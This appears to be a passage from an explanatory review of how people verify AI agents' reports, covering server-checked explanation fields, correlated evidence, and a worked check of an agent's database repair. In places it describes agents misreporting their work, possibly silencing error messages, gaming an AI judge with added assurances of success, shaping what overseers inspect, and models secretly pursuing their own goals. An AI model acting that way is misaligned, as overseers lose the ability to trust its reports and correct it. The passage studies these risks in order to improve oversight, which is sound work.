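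These accuracy figures measure agreement with a majority vote of three AI models. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison, so the judge's decisions and the labels may contain the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes misinterpreted the request or extracted a wrong fact. The solver does not use the agent's explanations, but a misleading explanation might still influence the model that supplies the solver's facts.

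### Checking an explanation before the action

In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) check an agent's claims before it acts. The agent must fill in fixed fields that state which tool it will use, on what and within what limits, and which untrusted documents it has read. A server compares these fields with its own records, such as the user's request and the agent's permissions.

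The server denies the action if a field contradicts a record, and sends it to a person for review if something is missing, uncertain or risky. The agent can't gain permissions by explaining itself well. Suppose the user allows changes to at most 100 rows and the proposed command would change 80. The agent could state any limit from 80 to 100, but 50 would understate the effect and 500 would exceed the permission.

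Zhu and Wang wrote 96 scenarios that each contained a serious contradiction. Accepting any written justification let the action through in 60 of them. Requiring the fixed fields without checking their content let 55 through, and checking the fields only against the proposed command let 35 through. The full comparison stopped all 96. Since they wrote both the rules and the scenarios, the result mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. The test also covers only whether the user had authorised the action, not whether it would work.

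If the same model plans an action and explains it, the plan and the explanation may contain the same error. The server's records help because they come from a source other than the model.

### Two pieces of evidence from one log

Suppose each of two pieces of evidence is favourable for 90 per cent of working repairs and 30 per cent of broken ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, both will be favourable for 81 per cent of working repairs (0.9 × 0.9) and 9 per cent of broken ones (0.3 × 0.3), so together they have a ratio of 9.

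Now suppose that both come from the same log, and that nine times in ten the second repeats the first. Both will be favourable for about 89 per cent of working repairs and 28 per cent of broken ones, a ratio of 3.2. An overseer who started at even odds would be 76 per cent confident that the repair works, not the 90 per cent found by multiplying the two ratios.

Overseers can look for such dependence by asking what single fault would make both pieces of evidence support a false claim. For example, an agent's summary and its chain-of-thought might repeat the same false belief, or two AI judges built on the same model might overlook the same error.

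*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical, larger version of this problem in which AI agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The papers would be persuasive if independent, but they might all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

If each of the ten papers had a ratio of 3, multiplying them would give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that would make all ten papers favourable even for a dangerous model, their combined ratio cannot exceed 10. The same limit applies to a report that an agent can fake one time in ten, though here nobody has faked anything.

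Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to come from the agents' common training, from biases that human reviewers share and from methods the papers have in common. Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal shared errors, because a group can be dependent even when every pair looks independent. Having an agent pick the most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the overseer would then have to trust the agent's selection.

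Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how strongly AI research is correlated. They accept that repeated testing corrects errors in many fields, but argue that safety researchers can't rely on it, since they might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous model. The database user is in a much better position, because a restart exposed the mistake without doing much harm.

### Ten minutes to check the database repair

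Suppose the user has ten minutes and will accept the repair only if she is at least 95 per cent confident that it works. She starts at 75 per cent. This is a little below the share of faithful claims in Yang and colleagues' sample, because this claim depends on code the agent may not have read closely. The times and rates in the table are invented.

| Check | Minutes | Favourable if the repair works | Favourable if it is broken | Confidence after a favourable result | Confidence after an unfavourable result |
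|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to confirm | 1 | 95% | 90% | 76% | 60% |
| Search the trace for a successful listing of the tables | 8 | 40% | 4% | 97% | 65% |
| Restart the server and watch for errors | 4 | 95% | 10% | 97% | 14% |
| Query the tables the indexers need | 6 | 98% | 2% | 99% | 6% |

Asking the agent takes little time, but no answer could raise her confidence to 95 per cent. Searching the trace could, but there is a 69 per cent chance that she would find no successful listing, which would leave her only 65 per cent confident with two minutes left.

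She should restart the server first. If the errors return, as they did in the real case, she can send the repair back after four minutes. If they don't, she is already confident enough to accept the repair. But the agent might have silenced the error messages, so she can use the remaining six minutes to run the query, which would still fail if the tables were missing.

The restart and the query aren't fully independent, because both would pass if a colleague had created the tables by hand, even if the set-up routine still discarded its commands. If hand-made tables explain every broken repair that passes the query, passing both checks has a ratio of about 47, not the 466 she would get by multiplying their separate ratios. The restart would then add nothing to the query as evidence that the routine works, although it is the only one of these checks that shows whether the indexers run. Starting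 from an empty copy of the database would rule out hand-made tables as the reason the checks pass.

She can leave the chain-of-thought for later, when she decides whether to let the agent run its own tests.

### What it costs to demand more evidence

Ten minutes may be too long to spend checking an ordinary repair. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. If a quarter of repairs fail, accepting them all unchecked would add an average of about three minutes of agent activity per repair, so a ten-minute check is worthwhile only if a failure would do other damage, such as losing data or misleading whoever continues the work. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that determine what people accept, merge or deploy.

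Longer records take more time to read, even for an AI model. When Vineis and colleagues asked a model to explain 548 traces directly, it failed to produce a narrative for 99 of them after up to 20 attempts each. Some traces were too long for the model to process at once. An overseer can save time by asking only for the record that would look different if the claim were false.

More detailed records also expose more private information. Hu and colleagues warn that logs of receipts can retain sensitive material from the sources an agent consulted. Zhu and Wang reduce this risk by storing hashes and short fixed fields instead of documents, but an investigator who later needs the documents can get them only if someone else kept them. Their system also allows a short free-text summary, in which an agent could still reveal something private. For the database repair, a query that returns no rows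 would confirm that the tables and columns exist, and it wouldn't show any customer's data.

The last drawback is that agents may learn to shape whatever overseers inspect. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict what tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect in research, because training agents to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

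Detailed feedback can add to this pressure. When Zhou and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 exactly which rules it had broken, the share of its responses judged safe rose from 71 to almost 100 per cent over three rounds. The model may have become safer, or it may partly have learned to satisfy those particular rules. To find out, an overseer would need a check that had not given the model feedback.

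Zhu and Wang recommend giving the agent only general reasons for a refusal and keeping the details for human auditors. This makes honest mistakes harder to correct, so an overseer might give detailed feedback on most checks and keep a few from the agent. For example, the user could tell the agent which tables were missing but choose for herself which columns to query after the next repair.
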